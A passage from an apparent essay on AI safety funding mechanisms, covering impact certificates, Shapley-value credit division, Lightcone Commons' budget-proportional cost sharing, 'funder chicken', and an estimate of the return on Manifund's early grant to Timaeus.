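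One reply is that buyers should pay for what a sensible person would have expected beforehand. The attack project then earns nothing even if it turns out well, so investors have no reason to back it. Sempere's suggestion to average shares over the possible outcomes works the same way. But the buyer then has to reconstruct old forecasts, and much of the appeal of certificates was that seeing what worked is easier than predicting it.

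The reply also holds only if nearly all buyers are careful. If there is a 50% chance that someone will pay 60 for a lucky success, the investor expects 0.25 × 60 = 15 for an outlay of 10, so the project still goes ahead. Manifund's rule that profits must go to charity weakens the incentive to fund such projects, and a central operator can refuse dangerous ones. An open ledger like the one for hypercerts has neither protection by default.

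### Whether anyone in safety pays by Shapley value

No AI safety funder, prize or joint project appears to have paid its contributors by Shapley value. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists impact markets, prediction markets and grantmaking by AI among the funding methods Manifund has tried, but not the Shapley value. Even Deep Funding uses jurors' weights instead of Shapley values.

The closest thing to Shapley division in AI safety funding is a rule for sharing costs. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026 and planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round, asks each funder to rank projects in the order it would support them. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. This rule is meant to be fair to each funder, and it doesn't require an estimate of what any of them would have done alone.

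For example, a funder with $8 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and one with $2 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 four to one, in proportion to their budgets, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000. The larger funder pays $80,000 in total and the smaller pays $70,000. A Shapley division of the cost would ignore the budgets. If the larger funder goes first, it pays $100,000 and the smaller adds $50,000. If the smaller goes first, it pays the full $150,000. Averaged over the two orders, the larger funder pays $50,000 and the smaller pays $100,000.

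Under either rule, the first funder would pay nothing if it hid its interest and the second covered the whole cost. Manifund calls waiting for another funder to pay "funder chicken". Lightcone Commons weakens one reason to wait by repaying early donors. If someone with a special budget gives a project $10,000 between rounds, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that budget. The donor can then support something else, but makes no profit from spotting the project first.

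Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what such a profit might be. In August 2023, people spending Manifund's money gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year. In 2026 it merged into a larger organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this estimate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

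The 20% is a guess. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and crediting Timaeus with half of the grant would raise the multiple to 133, while 5% would reduce it to 13. The calculation also ignores the dilution of early shareholders when a company issues new shares. If each year's donors had received a fifth of Timaeus, the 2023 donors' holding would have shrunk by a fifth in each of the next three years, and their return would be about 27 times their money.

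Both figures measure how much money Timaeus later attracted, not what the first grant changed. Timaeus's founder told Manifund that the early money let the group start months sooner. The grant's counterfactual impact may therefore be a few months of research, plus whatever followed from the head start. Its Shapley value would also depend on whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $455,000 later that year, would have supported a group that hadn't yet begun.
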